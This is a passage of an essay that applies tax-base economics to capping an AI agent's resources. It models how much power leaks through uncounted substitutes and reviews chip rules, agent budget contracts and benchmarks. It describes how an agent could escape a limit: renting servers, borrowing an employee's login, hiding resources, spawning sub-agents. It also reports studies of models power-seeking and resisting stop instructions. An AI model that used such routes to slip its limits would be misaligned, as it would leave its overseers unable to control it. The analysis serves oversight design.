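The method works only if the tax errors on close substitutes are uncorrelated. Owned and rented servers would probably violate this condition. They are close substitutes and about equally useful to an agent, but if the limit counts only owned servers, the charge on rented ones is far too low. The agent then shifts toward rented servers, and R² overstates how well the charge works.

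### When charging the proxy changes what it measures

A more basic assumption is that each product's harm per unit stays the same after the tax takes effect. Jacobsen and colleagues state this at the outset and leave cases where harm responds to the policy for future research. The assumption is reasonable for a refrigerator, but an agent can decide what to do with each server, so the harm per server may change in response to a limit.

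In the example with four types of server, suppose the agent responds to the charges by moving its riskiest work from the $3 type to the $1 type. The risk per hour is now $6, $2, $2 and $6, while the charges are still $1.60, $3.20, $4.80 and $6.40. The squared errors add up to 28.8, compared with 16 for a flat charge of $4, so the company would have done better to ignore price. It could not have foreseen this from the R² of 0.8 that it calculated beforehand.

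Charges for household rubbish show the problem. In 1992, Charlottesville, Virginia, began charging 80 cents for each bag or can. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1996), in *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag*, counted and weighed the rubbish of 75 households before and after the change. The number of containers fell by 37% but the weight by only 14%, so the average container became more than a third heavier. People also recycled more, which was a real improvement, but indirect measures suggested that illegal dumping might explain 28–43% of the reduction in rubbish. An official who counted only containers would have greatly overestimated the effect.

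European carmakers did something similar with fuel tests. Before 2007, no European rule depended directly on a car's fuel rating. The European Union then announced a limit on average carbon emissions, calculated from a laboratory test, and many countries tied their car taxes to the same test. If manufacturers had not changed their cars, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers actually bought between 2004 and 2015. For cars built before 2007, the gap was small and fairly stable. For 2014 models, it averaged more than 50%. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the rules came in was false.

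The carmakers could do this by removing side mirrors and optional equipment from the test car, taping over the seams in its bodywork, overinflating its tyres, or tuning the engine for the test's fixed sequence of speeds. The test had already supplied the ratings on consumer labels for about a decade before 2007, but the gap did not grow comparably in that period. A proxy's years of reliability are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once money or permissions depend on it.

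R² can also fail to reveal this kind of gaming after it has happened. If every carmaker understated fuel use by the same proportion, the ratings would still show exactly which cars were worse, and R² would be 1, but total emissions would be higher than the regulator thought. The same would be true if all of a company's agents moved an equal share of their work onto uncounted resources.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers usually came out ahead when manufacturers gamed a strict standard, even if the buyers believed the misleading ratings, because honest compliance would have made cars more expensive. The staff who rely on an AI agent might likewise prefer one that gets around its limits, since it would do more work for them, and that preference would make them poor monitors.

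### A model of the power that remains

How much power an agent loses depends on what share of its resources the limit counts and on how easily it can replace the counted ones. Adapting Slemrod and Kopczuk's model of the tax base shows how the two interact. The taxpayer becomes an agent, and the taxpayer's wellbeing becomes the agent's power. The agent has a fixed budget, M, and acquires many kinds of resource, but the company charges for only some of them. Slemrod and Kopczuk didn't propose this use of the model, and the calculations that follow are illustrations.

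The main version of their model has Cobb-Douglas preferences, with fixed spending shares. They also describe an extension in which goods can be closer or more distant substitutes, depending on one added number, s, the elasticity of substitution. If one resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, the agent's use of it falls by about s% relative to its use of the other. The Cobb-Douglas case is s = 1.

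Let C be the amount of counted resources and U the amount of uncounted ones, both valued at prices before the charge. Coverage, b, is the share of its budget that the agent would spend on counted resources if there were no charge. The agent's power is

V = [b^(1/s) × C^((s−1)/s) + (1−b)^(1/s) × U^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

and its budget is

C / (1−t) + U = M

because each dollar's worth of counted resources costs 1/(1−t) dollars. To get the most power from its budget, the agent adjusts its purchases until the last dollar spent on either kind adds the same amount of power. This happens when

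C / U = [b / (1−b)] × (1−t)^s

Substituting this into the budget gives the two amounts:

C = b × (1−t)^s × M / k

U = (1−b) × M / k

where k stands for b(1−t)^(s−1) + (1−b). Putting both amounts back into the formula for power gives V = M × k^(1/(s−1)). Without a charge, k is 1 and the agent's power is simply M. The share of its power that remains is therefore

power left = [b(1−t)^(s−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(s−1))

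When s is 1, this becomes (1−t)^b, which is the effect of the tax on wellbeing in Slemrod and Kopczuk's main version. A result of 63% means the agent has as much power as it would with 63% of its budget and no limit. This notion of power is much simpler than Turner and colleagues' POWER, since it leaves out the states an agent can reach and the goals it might have.

Suppose the agent has a $100,000 budget and would spend $80,000 on counted resources and $20,000 on uncounted ones. The company then introduces a 50% charge.

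| | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted resources (before: $80,000) | $40,000 | $25,000 | $400 |
| Uncounted resources (before: $20,000) | $20,000 | $50,000 | $99,200 |
| Leakage | 0% | 55% | 99.5% |
| Power left | 57% | 63% | 84% |

With s at 10, the company's register would show a fall of 99.5%, but the agent would lose only 16% of its power. It would lose some power because the uncounted resources aren't perfect replacements, and relying on them almost entirely would leave it with a less useful mix than before.

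The elasticity of counted resources (again compensated) equals s times the share of the agent's budget spent on uncounted resources. After the 50% charge, it is 0.2 when s is 1, 1.5 when s is 3 and 9.9 when s is 10. A tax economist would see 9.9 as a sign of a badly designed base, but a company that looked only at its register might easily take it for success.

### Why the last gaps matter most

The next table shows how much power an agent keeps under a 50% charge at different levels of coverage.

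| Coverage, b | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 79% | 93% |
| 80% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 90% | 54% | 57% | 78% |
| 95% | 52% | 54% | 72% |
| 99% | 50% | 51% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The company gets most of the benefit from counting the first 80% of resources if they are hard to replace, and from counting the last few if they are easy to replace. With s at 10, raising coverage from 50% to 80% reduces the agent's power by 9 percentage points, while raising it from 99% to 100% reduces it by 11.

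The dividing line is s = 2, where the power left is exactly 1 − b × t and each extra point of coverage removes the same amount of power. When s is above 2, each point removes more than the one before. In Yitzhaki's problem, by contrast, each step saves less than the one before, so a tax authority can stop once the next step costs more than it saves. A company that applied this rule to an agent whose resources were easy to replace might stop very early, because the first steps achieve so little, even if full coverage would be well worth its cost.

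Raising the charge is a poor alternative to closing the gaps. As t approaches 100%, the charge becomes a ban on counted resources, and if s is above 1, the power left approaches

(1−b)^(1/(s−1))

When s is 10 and coverage is 95%, a ban leaves the agent with 71.7% of its power, and the 50% charge leaves it with 72.0%. To halve the agent's power, a ban would have to cover 75% of its resources if s were 3 and 99.8% if s were 10.

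This problem would not show up in the Cobb-Douglas version of the model, where s is 1. In that version the agent needs some of every resource, so a ban on even 5% of its resources would leave it with no power at all. Slemrod and Kopczuk could reasonably use that version to study moderate tax rates, but it greatly overstates the effect of banning things that an agent can replace.

### Caps as very high charges

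A company is probably more likely to impose a cap than a charge. An agent that has reached its cap can't buy another server that counts toward it at any price, so for that next server the cap acts like a charge of 100%. We can measure the cap's overall strength by the charge that would lead the agent to choose the same mix of resources.

If the company caps counted resources at $10,000, the agent with $80,000 of counted and $20,000 of uncounted resources spends the other $90,000 on uncounted ones. If s is 3, it would have chosen the same mix under a charge of about 70%. If s were 10, a charge of 30% would have been enough, because an agent with close substitutes loses little by switching.

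The cap leaves the agent more power than the equivalent charge does. With s at 3, the agent keeps 64% of its power under the cap and 52% under the 70% charge. The charge takes part of the agent's budget, whereas the cap leaves all of it available for uncounted resources. A company could remove this difference by reducing the agent's budget when it imposes the cap. The difference also disappears as the cap approaches zero, because an agent that buys no counted resources pays no charge.

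Gaps in coverage matter much more under a tight cap or a high charge than under a mild one. With s at 3, a 10% charge leaves the agent 92% of its power if coverage is 80%, and 90% if coverage is complete. At a 50% charge the figures are 63% and 50%, and at 90% they are 46% and 10%. Similarly, the benefit of a wider base in the tax model rises steeply with the tax rate. An incomplete list of resources is therefore good enough for a company that only wants to discourage waste, but not for one that relies on a strict cap to keep an agent weak.

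### The model's assumptions

The fixed budget is probably the most important simplification. An agent that could earn or borrow money could buy back the power it had lost. Under a 50% charge, it would need to double its budget if coverage were complete, but increase it by only about 20% if coverage were 80% and s were 10. If the company also counted and limited the agent's income, the budget would be fixed in practice as well as in the model.

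The model also assumes that the agent can buy any amount of uncounted resources at the same price. With s at 10, it buys almost five times as many as before. One agent renting servers wouldn't affect the market, but thousands of agents switching to the same substitute might drive up its price, and each would then keep less power than the table shows. If the price of uncounted resources doubled, the agent would keep 50% of its power, the same as if the company's 50% charge covered everything.

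A single value of s implies that every pair of resources is equally easy to exchange, which is unlikely. An agent may have many ways to get computing time but only one way to get permission to make payments. If some resource is essential and has no substitute, a company could restrain the agent by controlling that resource alone, without high coverage of the rest. But an uncounted resource that is a nearly perfect substitute for the counted ones would weaken the limit more than its small share of the budget suggests.

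Measuring b is harder than it looks for the same reason. The model assumes the agent uses some of every resource from the start, so the company could calculate b from the agent's spending records. But for the agent with forty servers, coverage would have looked complete in those records until the day it began renting.

As in the tax model, the company sees every resource it has decided to count. If the agent could hide a tenth of its counted resources, actual coverage would be 85.5% instead of the nominal 95%, and with s at 10, a 50% charge would leave the agent with 81% of its power instead of 72%. The list of resources is also fixed, but an agent that discovered a new kind of resource, or a new use for an old one, would lower b without any change in the company's rule.

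The agent in the model finds the best mix of resources immediately and without using any of its budget. A less capable agent might not notice a substitute, or might waste much of its budget looking for one. In either case, a new limit would work better at first than later. If the other assumptions hold, the table gives an upper bound on the power such an agent keeps. Because s depends partly on the agent's skill, a company could raise s just by replacing the underlying AI model with a better one.

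Finally, power in the model rises in proportion to the agent's budget. Some tasks may instead have a threshold, such as a minimum amount of computing needed to do them at all. If a dangerous task required 90% of the agent's original power, a limit that left it with 84% would prevent the task. If the task required only 40%, even complete coverage with a 50% charge would fail to prevent it. The company would have to know roughly where the threshold was to judge whether 84% was a good result.

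## Which of an agent's resources a limit would have to count

The model of remaining power assumes that a company knows which of its agent's resources count toward the limit. In practice, someone has to list those resources and find a reliable record of each. An agent may hold a resource itself, rent it, borrow it through someone else's account, or direct another agent or a hired person who has it. These are often close substitutes, which is when gaps in coverage matter most.

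An agent that runs a shop in San Francisco has several of these resources. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses, put the agent, called Luna, in charge of a store named Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

### Money and stock that the agent holds

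An AI agent can't normally own property, so "holding" a resource here means the company has put it under the agent's direct control. Luna's $100,000 is the simplest case because the bank keeps the record and the company can check the balance at any time without relying on the agent.

An agent can turn money into other things. If Luna spent $60,000 on stock, the bank balance would fall to $40,000, but the store's total resources would stay near $100,000. A limit on cash would miss most of those resources. To count the stock as well, someone would have to value it and check that it was there.

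An agent's own records may be wrong even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo became overloaded, lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A company relying on those records would have overestimated what the agent held. Suppliers' delivery records or a physical count would be more reliable, but would cost more to obtain.

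KTVU reports that Luna made some large unnecessary orders. A cap on stock might have prevented them, but it would also prevent a sensible large order before a holiday. The company could base the cap on expected sales, but then it would need a sales forecast that didn't come from Luna.

### Rented computing and the 2026 chip rule

The agent that replaced thirty of its own servers with twenty-four rented ones exploited a gap that also existed in American export controls. Those controls limit companies and countries, not AI agents, but they are a useful example of a government extending a limit on possession to cover rental.

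*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, concluded that they didn't apply to computing capacity provided through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip without a licence could therefore use the same chip in a data centre in a third country.

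The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to give certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a lot of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it aims to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipment.

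Counting rented chips required many more decisions than counting shipped ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main ones. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving a covered company above the threshold.

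Some substitutes may remain. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group, not to everything that one customer rents. A Chinese company that rented 10 million units from each of three unconnected data centres might therefore stay outside the rule while using 30 million in total. It could also rent chips that don't rely on American technology. There is no evidence yet of how much companies will do either, since data centres already serving them have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

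The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, because the Bureau of Industry and Security thinks they don't pose the same threat. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary business, but someone now has to find out what a rented chip is doing as well as who is renting it. A company could exempt its agent's nightly backups from a limit on servers. The agent would then have a reason to describe other work as backups, much as taxpayers rename income.

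The cloud provider's bill is the obvious record of an agent's rented servers, but the company still has to choose a unit. Renting 240 servers for one hour and renting 24 for ten hours both come to 240 server-hours, so they count equally toward a cap on server-hours. The shorter rental counts ten times as much toward a cap on the number of servers in use at once. Limiting simultaneous servers is probably better at preventing a sudden increase in the agent's power, but renting is useful because it allows short bursts of computing, for example when a team wants to test a program thoroughly the day before its release.

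### Accounts that belong to someone else

Much of what Luna used was not in its own name. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs signed the lease and gave the agent a corporate credit card, a phone number, an email address and internet access. Andon Labs is presumably the tenant on the lease and the card company's customer, so a search for property in Luna's name might find nothing.

Andon Labs knew about these resources because it had supplied them. Resources that an agent finds for itself are harder to count. Suppose an employee lets an agent use their work account to prepare a report, and the account can also start a hundred cloud servers belonging to another team. If the agent starts them, the cloud provider's record will show that the employee started them.

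To count borrowed resources, the company has to connect each use to the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed doing this with agent identifiers, which are labels on an agent's requests that show a bank or cloud provider that an agent is involved, and possibly which agent and whose. The paper suggests using them for significant actions, such as purchases or requests for more than a certain amount of computing. Within a company, giving every agent its own login would partly serve the same purpose. Neither would help if the agent signed in with a person's password and left off the label.

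The company also has to decide whether to count what the agent uses or everything it could use. If an agent books a $600 flight on an employee's card with a $20,000 credit limit, the count could be $600 or $20,000. The larger figure is closer to power in Turner and colleagues' sense, which includes options the agent doesn't take. But most office assistants work through an employee's email, calendar and card. If the company counted everything those accounts could do, an agent that only booked travel might exceed its limit on the first day.

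A separate card with a $1,000 limit would bring the two figures much closer together, but the company would have to issue and manage such cards for all its agents, and an employee would have to step in whenever a flight cost more than $1,000.

### Other agents and hired people

Andon Labs runs its shops and cafés with a lead agent that directs sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customer communication. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. Luna hired two full-time workers for the San Francisco store in a similar way. Lichtenberg notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. This protects the workers, but the payroll alone wouldn't show that they take instructions from an agent, so the company would also need to record who directs whom.

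Agents can also find help outside the company. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people whom AI agents can hire for physical jobs, such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a blockchain network where agents hire and pay one another without human involvement.

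Counting an agent's money covers some of the help it gets from others. If the agent pays a courier $500 from a counted budget, it has $500 less for everything else, and counting the courier too would count the same resource twice. But counting money misses the resources a helper already has. A contractor may have a van and a set of keys, and a sub-agent may have its own cloud account. An employee may also do what the agent asks in an email without any payment, which leaves nothing in the financial records.

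Sub-agents are particularly hard to count because an agent can create one just by calling another copy of the same model. *Visibility into AI Agents* noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, and that stopping an agent from causing harm might require stopping its sub-agents too. Researchers have also proposed penalizing an agent for the power it could itself attain, but such penalties can miss power it exercises through a separate agent.

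Counting every helper against an agent's limit could make the agent less safe. Luna might postpone calling an electrician, or an office agent might stop asking staff to check its work. A company could exempt requests for advice and review, but it would then have to tell a request for advice from an instruction.

### A budget that includes sub-agents

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose a way to limit an agent and its sub-agents together. They draw on contract theory rather than public finance, so treating their design as a choice of tax base is an extrapolation. A contract lists the tools an agent may use, sets a time limit and caps each resource separately. Their example caps include 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, 300 seconds of computing time and $5 of external cost. The contract ends when the agent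 reaches any cap.

When an agent delegates work, the budgets of its sub-agents must add up to no more than its own. Without this rule, an agent capped at 100,000 tokens could get around the cap by creating ten sub-agents with 100,000 each, and each of those could create ten more. The 111 agents would have 11.1 million tokens between them. Under the rule, they would share the original 100,000.

A time limit alone doesn't have this effect, because ten sub-agents can all work during the same five minutes. The contract needs the separate budget for computing time, which adds up across agents.

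Ye and Tan tested the delegation rule on fifty research topics. One agent searched for information, another analysed it and a third wrote a report. The three agents had a total budget of 100,000 tokens, and the first could make at most six web searches. The agents' individual budgets never added up to more than the total. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it.

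The overrun was possible because the system can count the tokens used by a call to a language model only after the call has finished. It can refuse the next call but can't stop the current one when it reaches the budget. Ye and Tan suggest keeping back 10–15% of the total for unexpected use. If the total were 100,000 tokens and the other agents used their full shares, that reserve wouldn't quite cover an overrun of 16,000. A company can reduce the problem by limiting the length of each response in advance. For a limit on power, it would also matter whether the agent could do something dangerous in a single call.

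In a test on 70 programming problems, agents with a cap of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision solved 37 and used an average of 3,461 tokens on each problem. With no token cap and up to six rounds, they solved 42 and used an average of 34,606. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance, but the test is too small to rule out a real loss. The token cap itself probably accounted for little of the saving, since the average without it was already below 50,000. The saving seems more likely to have come from the limit on revisions, prompts telling the agents how much budget remained, and the absence of a few runs that used extremely large numbers of tokens.

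These experiments test whether agents stay within a budget, but not what happens when an agent tries to replace tokens with something the contract leaves out. The agent might have a free outside service do much of the thinking, or persuade an employee to run a program on another account. It might also switch to a more capable model and get more from each token, although the cap on cost would catch some of that. The delegation rule covers only sub-agents that the system creates or knows about, so a separate agent with its own funding wouldn't appear in the total. The fifty trials without a violation therefore provide little evidence about leakage.

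### Counting tools instead of amounts

A company could also count what an agent is able to do. In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) define an agent's power as Φ(s), the set of tools available to it in its current state s. An agent that can read files and send email has a smaller set than one that can also make payments.

This definition covers all four kinds of resource to some extent. An agent without a payment tool will find it harder to rent servers or hire a courier, wherever the money comes from. The set of tools depends on the state, so the company would have to check it again whenever the agent signed in to a new account. An administrator's login, for example, might add dozens of tools at once.

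The number of tools is a poor measure, however. Suppose a company replaces an agent's separate tools for reading files, sending email and searching the web with a terminal that can run any command. The agent now has one tool instead of three but can do far more. The definition also treats two agents with the same payment tool as equally powerful, even if one has access to $50 and the other to $5 million. A limit would therefore need both a list of tools and caps on amounts. Ye and Tan's contract has both, so an agent hired to analyse data can't make payments even if it technically has access to a payment tool.

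Checking tools takes less bookkeeping than valuing stock or tracking every server, but each restriction blocks small uses as well as large ones. An agent without the payment tool can't rent a thousand servers, but it also can't buy a $10 data set.

### Cloud, payment and model providers as reporters

Most of these resources come from businesses that already keep records. Tax authorities get much better compliance on income that an independent third party reports, and a company could try the same approach with its agent's suppliers. It would need regular totals from each supplier and a way to tell which use was the agent's.

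Cloud providers already face some duties of this kind. The November chip rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licences for certain chips. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a summary of that rule, exporters must verify the checks on customers and give the agency lists of intended remote users of rented computing who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them.

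These reports identify companies and wouldn't show which of a company's agents used the computing. Each provider also sees only the computing it supplies. An agent that rented eight servers from each of three providers would look like a small customer to each of them. The company could find the total of twenty-four only if the providers used the same identifier for the agent, or if all three bills came to the company.

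Payment providers can see transactions with many sellers, so they can help find suppliers that the company didn't know about. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow until the job is finished, so it should have a record of the amount and probably of the job. But the price of a job is a weak guide to how much power it gives an agent. An agent could spend $50 on a delivery or on an hour's help from someone with keys to a server room.

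Agents that pay each other directly may be harder to trace, since a payment record is useful only if someone can connect the account to a particular agent. The lasting reputations that agents build up in the network Ramesh describes might help by giving them some reason to remain identifiable. An agent that changed its identity to escape a limit would presumably lose its reputation and find it harder to get work, although a newly created sub-agent would have no reputation to lose.

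Model providers are probably in the best position to detect sub-agents, because every sub-agent needs a model. *Visibility into AI Agents* explains that a firm running a model as a service can by default see all of the model's inputs and outputs. The firm may still be unable to tell whether a person or another agent started a new session. The paper suggests that an agent's identifier could include this information.

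The timing of a count can matter as much as its accuracy. Ye and Tan describe a research system of four agents. In late 2025, two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the engineering team found out only when a $47,000 bill arrived. The provider had counted the usage, but nobody at the company was monitoring it. If the cost was spread evenly, a daily report would have revealed the problem after about $4,300.

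The reports also have to reach someone other than the agent. Luna has an email address, and an agent that handles a company's correspondence might receive the invoices for its own computing. Sending them directly to the finance department would be a simple precaution.

Detailed reports would create a privacy problem, since the text an agent sends to a model may include customers' records or trade secrets. Daily totals of tokens, server-hours and dollars would be enough to enforce a limit on amounts, and the provider could keep the text to itself. *Visibility into AI Agents* similarly notes that a provider can monitor an agent in real time without storing a log of its activity. But totals wouldn't reveal that an agent had persuaded an employee to lend it a password.

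Outsiders also have trouble checking what a model provider tells them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that people outside the leading AI companies have limited information about how those companies design and test their systems. If an AI company wants to limit an agent that runs on its own model in its own data centre, it is both provider and customer, so its reports are not independent.

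Some agents have no model provider, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open model. A company could still notice the extra computing if its agent ran such a model on the company's own servers. If the agent used someone else's servers, their owner would have the best record but might not know that the agent was there.

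## Measuring how an AI agent responds to a limit

A limit on one resource removes less of an agent's power if the agent can easily switch to something else. A company could count every resource it knows about without learning how readily its agent would switch. Economists use tax returns to estimate how taxpayers respond to taxes. For AI agents, the evidence comes from simulations and tests of language models, and very little of it concerns switching between resources.

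### Simulated taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. An agent's reward rises with the coins it has and falls with the work it does. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has earned a higher reward. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. A separate learning program sets the tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the agents.

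The high-earning agents learned, without being programmed to, to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the study, attributes this to tax schedules with lower rates at the top. Suppose an agent pays 40% on its first 100 coins each year and 20% on the rest. If it earns 100 coins in each of two years, it owes 80 coins in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it owes 60. With the two rates reversed, alternating would raise its tax from 40 coins to 60. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw no alternating under a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

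The agents were changing when they received their income, which Slemrod found to be the strongest response among human taxpayers. Their behaviour supports the idea that avoidance depends partly on the rules, although here the cause was the rate schedule. The tax already applied to all income, so a broader base would not have stopped them, but a flat rate would have.

The simulation also shows how an estimated elasticity can mislead. An ordinary regression of income on tax rates gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but a standard formula for optimal tax rates worked best when the elasticity was assumed to be about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between agents. When the tax rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and poorer agents earned less even though their own tax rates had not changed. A company that tested its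 agents one at a time could miss similar effects.

These agents were small neural networks trained in a single environment for up to a billion steps. They could respond only with the actions their designers had given them, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the study's ranking of tax policies depends on this restriction. Agents built on language models have far more options, but they usually face a new limit without any training on it.

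### Language models with prices and budgets

The experiment in *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to testing a resource limit. A model sees 60 items of eight kinds, one at a time. It may claim a few kinds, and each claim earns a point for the current item and for every later item of the same kind. The best strategy is to wait and see which kinds recur. The items are coloured balls in an abstract version and maths problems in another, where the model has to write a program to claim a kind.

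Wang and Xu varied the cap and the charge separately for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The cap was one, three or five kinds, and the charge ranged from 0 to 24 points per purchase. In the abstract version, Haiku bought 14–35% of new kinds on first sight when there was no charge and 1–6% when the charge was 24 points. When it had to write code, it bought at least 85% of new kinds on first sight at every charge.

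The charge made Haiku wait longer before buying in the abstract version, but it did not reduce the number of purchases. At a charge of 24 points, hardly any kind recurs often enough to earn those points back. With a cap of one purchase, Haiku still made that purchase in all 24 runs of both versions. It lost an average of 10.5 points in the abstract version and 14.1 in the coding version, whereas it would have lost nothing by never buying.

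A larger budget may also have little effect on what an agent chooses. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave models research questions and a set of priced tools, from a local search for 18 units to a thorough research tool for 260. On 115 questions that required the expensive tool, finding the answer took about 322 units in all. GPT-5.4 sensibly never used the tool on a budget of 202 units, but on a budget of 644 it still used it for only three questions. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the expensive tool unnecessarily when it had more to spend. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, it used the tool about 1% of the time on a budget of 240 units and 19% of the time on a budget of 480.

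In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 spent less on average than the other two models that used these tools, but more per success, because it often gave up or guessed. A company that looked only at spending might mistake giving up or guessing for restraint.

The same model can respond very differently in another setting. *PriceBench* (2026) measured how strongly models react to prices when making bookings and found that the strongest reaction was more than ten times the weakest. GPT-5.4 was the most price-sensitive model in that study. Prices and budgets are different, but the contrast suggests that a company should test the specific model on the kind of work it has in mind.

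Current models are also poor at judging what they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, partway through a task, to estimate how much more they would need to finish it. In all four test settings, every model guessed too low more often than too high. On tasks that eventually failed, the models usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the attempt. *R³-Bench* (2026) found that models sharing one budget among several problems often kept to their original plan after their tools returned new information. An agent that manages a budget this poorly may also be slow to find substitutes.

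None of these experiments varied which resources counted toward the limit, so they can't provide an estimate of leakage. There are theoretical reasons to expect some leakage. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats calls to outside tools as a replacement for a model's own reasoning, much as a factory can replace labour with machines. On that view, an agent with a tight limit on tokens would use tools more.

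### Token elasticity

In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini to add up the hours in someone's weekly schedule, reasoning step by step. With no limit, it used 258 tokens. When the prompt told it to use fewer than 50, it used 86. When they cut the limit by 80%, to 10, it used 157 tokens, 83% more than with the limit of 50. Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity", which sounds as if it came from public finance.

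Despite the name, this is weak compliance, not avoidance. Avoidance would lower the number of counted tokens while the model got the same work done by other means. All 157 tokens were counted, and the model did none of the work by other means. The limit was also only a request, with no charge or penalty for exceeding it. Han and colleagues think the model "gives up" on the instruction when a very small budget seems impossible to meet.

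Later results fit this explanation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used 433 tokens of reasoning when asked for 256, but only 735 when asked for 1,024. Evasion would not explain why the model stopped so far short of the larger limit. It seems to use roughly the length that suits the problem. *BudgetThinker* (2025) found that a model followed token limits poorly at first and much better after it was trained to follow them, so part of the problem is probably a lack of skill.

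A model could still avoid a limit that covered only some of its tokens. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which the system ends a model's reasoning at a set point and makes it start its answer. The model could then continue reasoning in its answer. If the system cut 1,000 tokens of reasoning and the answer grew by 700, leakage would be 70%. The study also has an overall limit of 32,000 tokens, which would cover both reasoning and answer.

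### Unneeded resources and risky choices

The SysAdmin benchmark, in which models maintain a simulated computer, measures whether they take more than a job requires. Azarm and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and two models each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 families. They varied whether the instructions included a threat to shut the model down if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they included a notice that someone would check its work for shortcuts. Before correction for excessive flagging, the rate of power-seeking was 2.0% with neither, 1.0% with the threat alone, and 2.1% with the notice, whether or not the threat was present. Each model had only ten runs in each condition, so these small differences could easily be due to chance.

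Models acquired unneeded resources even less often, at an average rate of 0.87% before correction. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate, 3.7%. Some models also resisted legitimate instructions to stop work, and the study counted this behavior separately.

These low rates are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a limit, because Azarm and colleagues didn't cap or charge for any resource. Their standard would also miss the most important kind of substitution. If a job needs thirty-four servers and an agent capped at ten rents the other twenty-four, it has taken no more than the job requires, so it would pass the SysAdmin test even though leakage was 80%.

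A limit can also change how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to stop when its budget reaches zero. In one example, an assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the conversation ends if the user's satisfaction runs out. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of raising satisfaction by 10 points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 20, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of raising it by 10 and a 5% chance of lowering it by 100, for an average gain of 4.5.

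The moderate answer is better on these figures. But if the user has only 10 points left and there is one round to go, the assistant can't lose more than 10. To the assistant, the moderate answer is now worth 8 and the extreme one 9, so it chooses the extreme one. With many rounds left, the same agent may become too cautious, because it would lose all its later rewards by stopping early. This result is about ideal agents, but it suggests that a test should record both resource use and mistakes that cause large losses, especially when an agent is close to its limit.

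### A test that varies charge and coverage

In Kopczuk's regression, the elasticity varies with the tax base. A company could test for a similar relationship directly by changing the charge and the list of counted resources independently, and assigning each run's conditions at random.

The test would take place in a closed environment with several ways to get computing, such as owned servers, rented servers and a free outside service. The environment would record the use of all three, but only some would carry a charge. Fresh copies of the agent would attempt the same tasks many times, with charges of, say, 0%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and with a narrow or a broad list of counted resources. The regression would be

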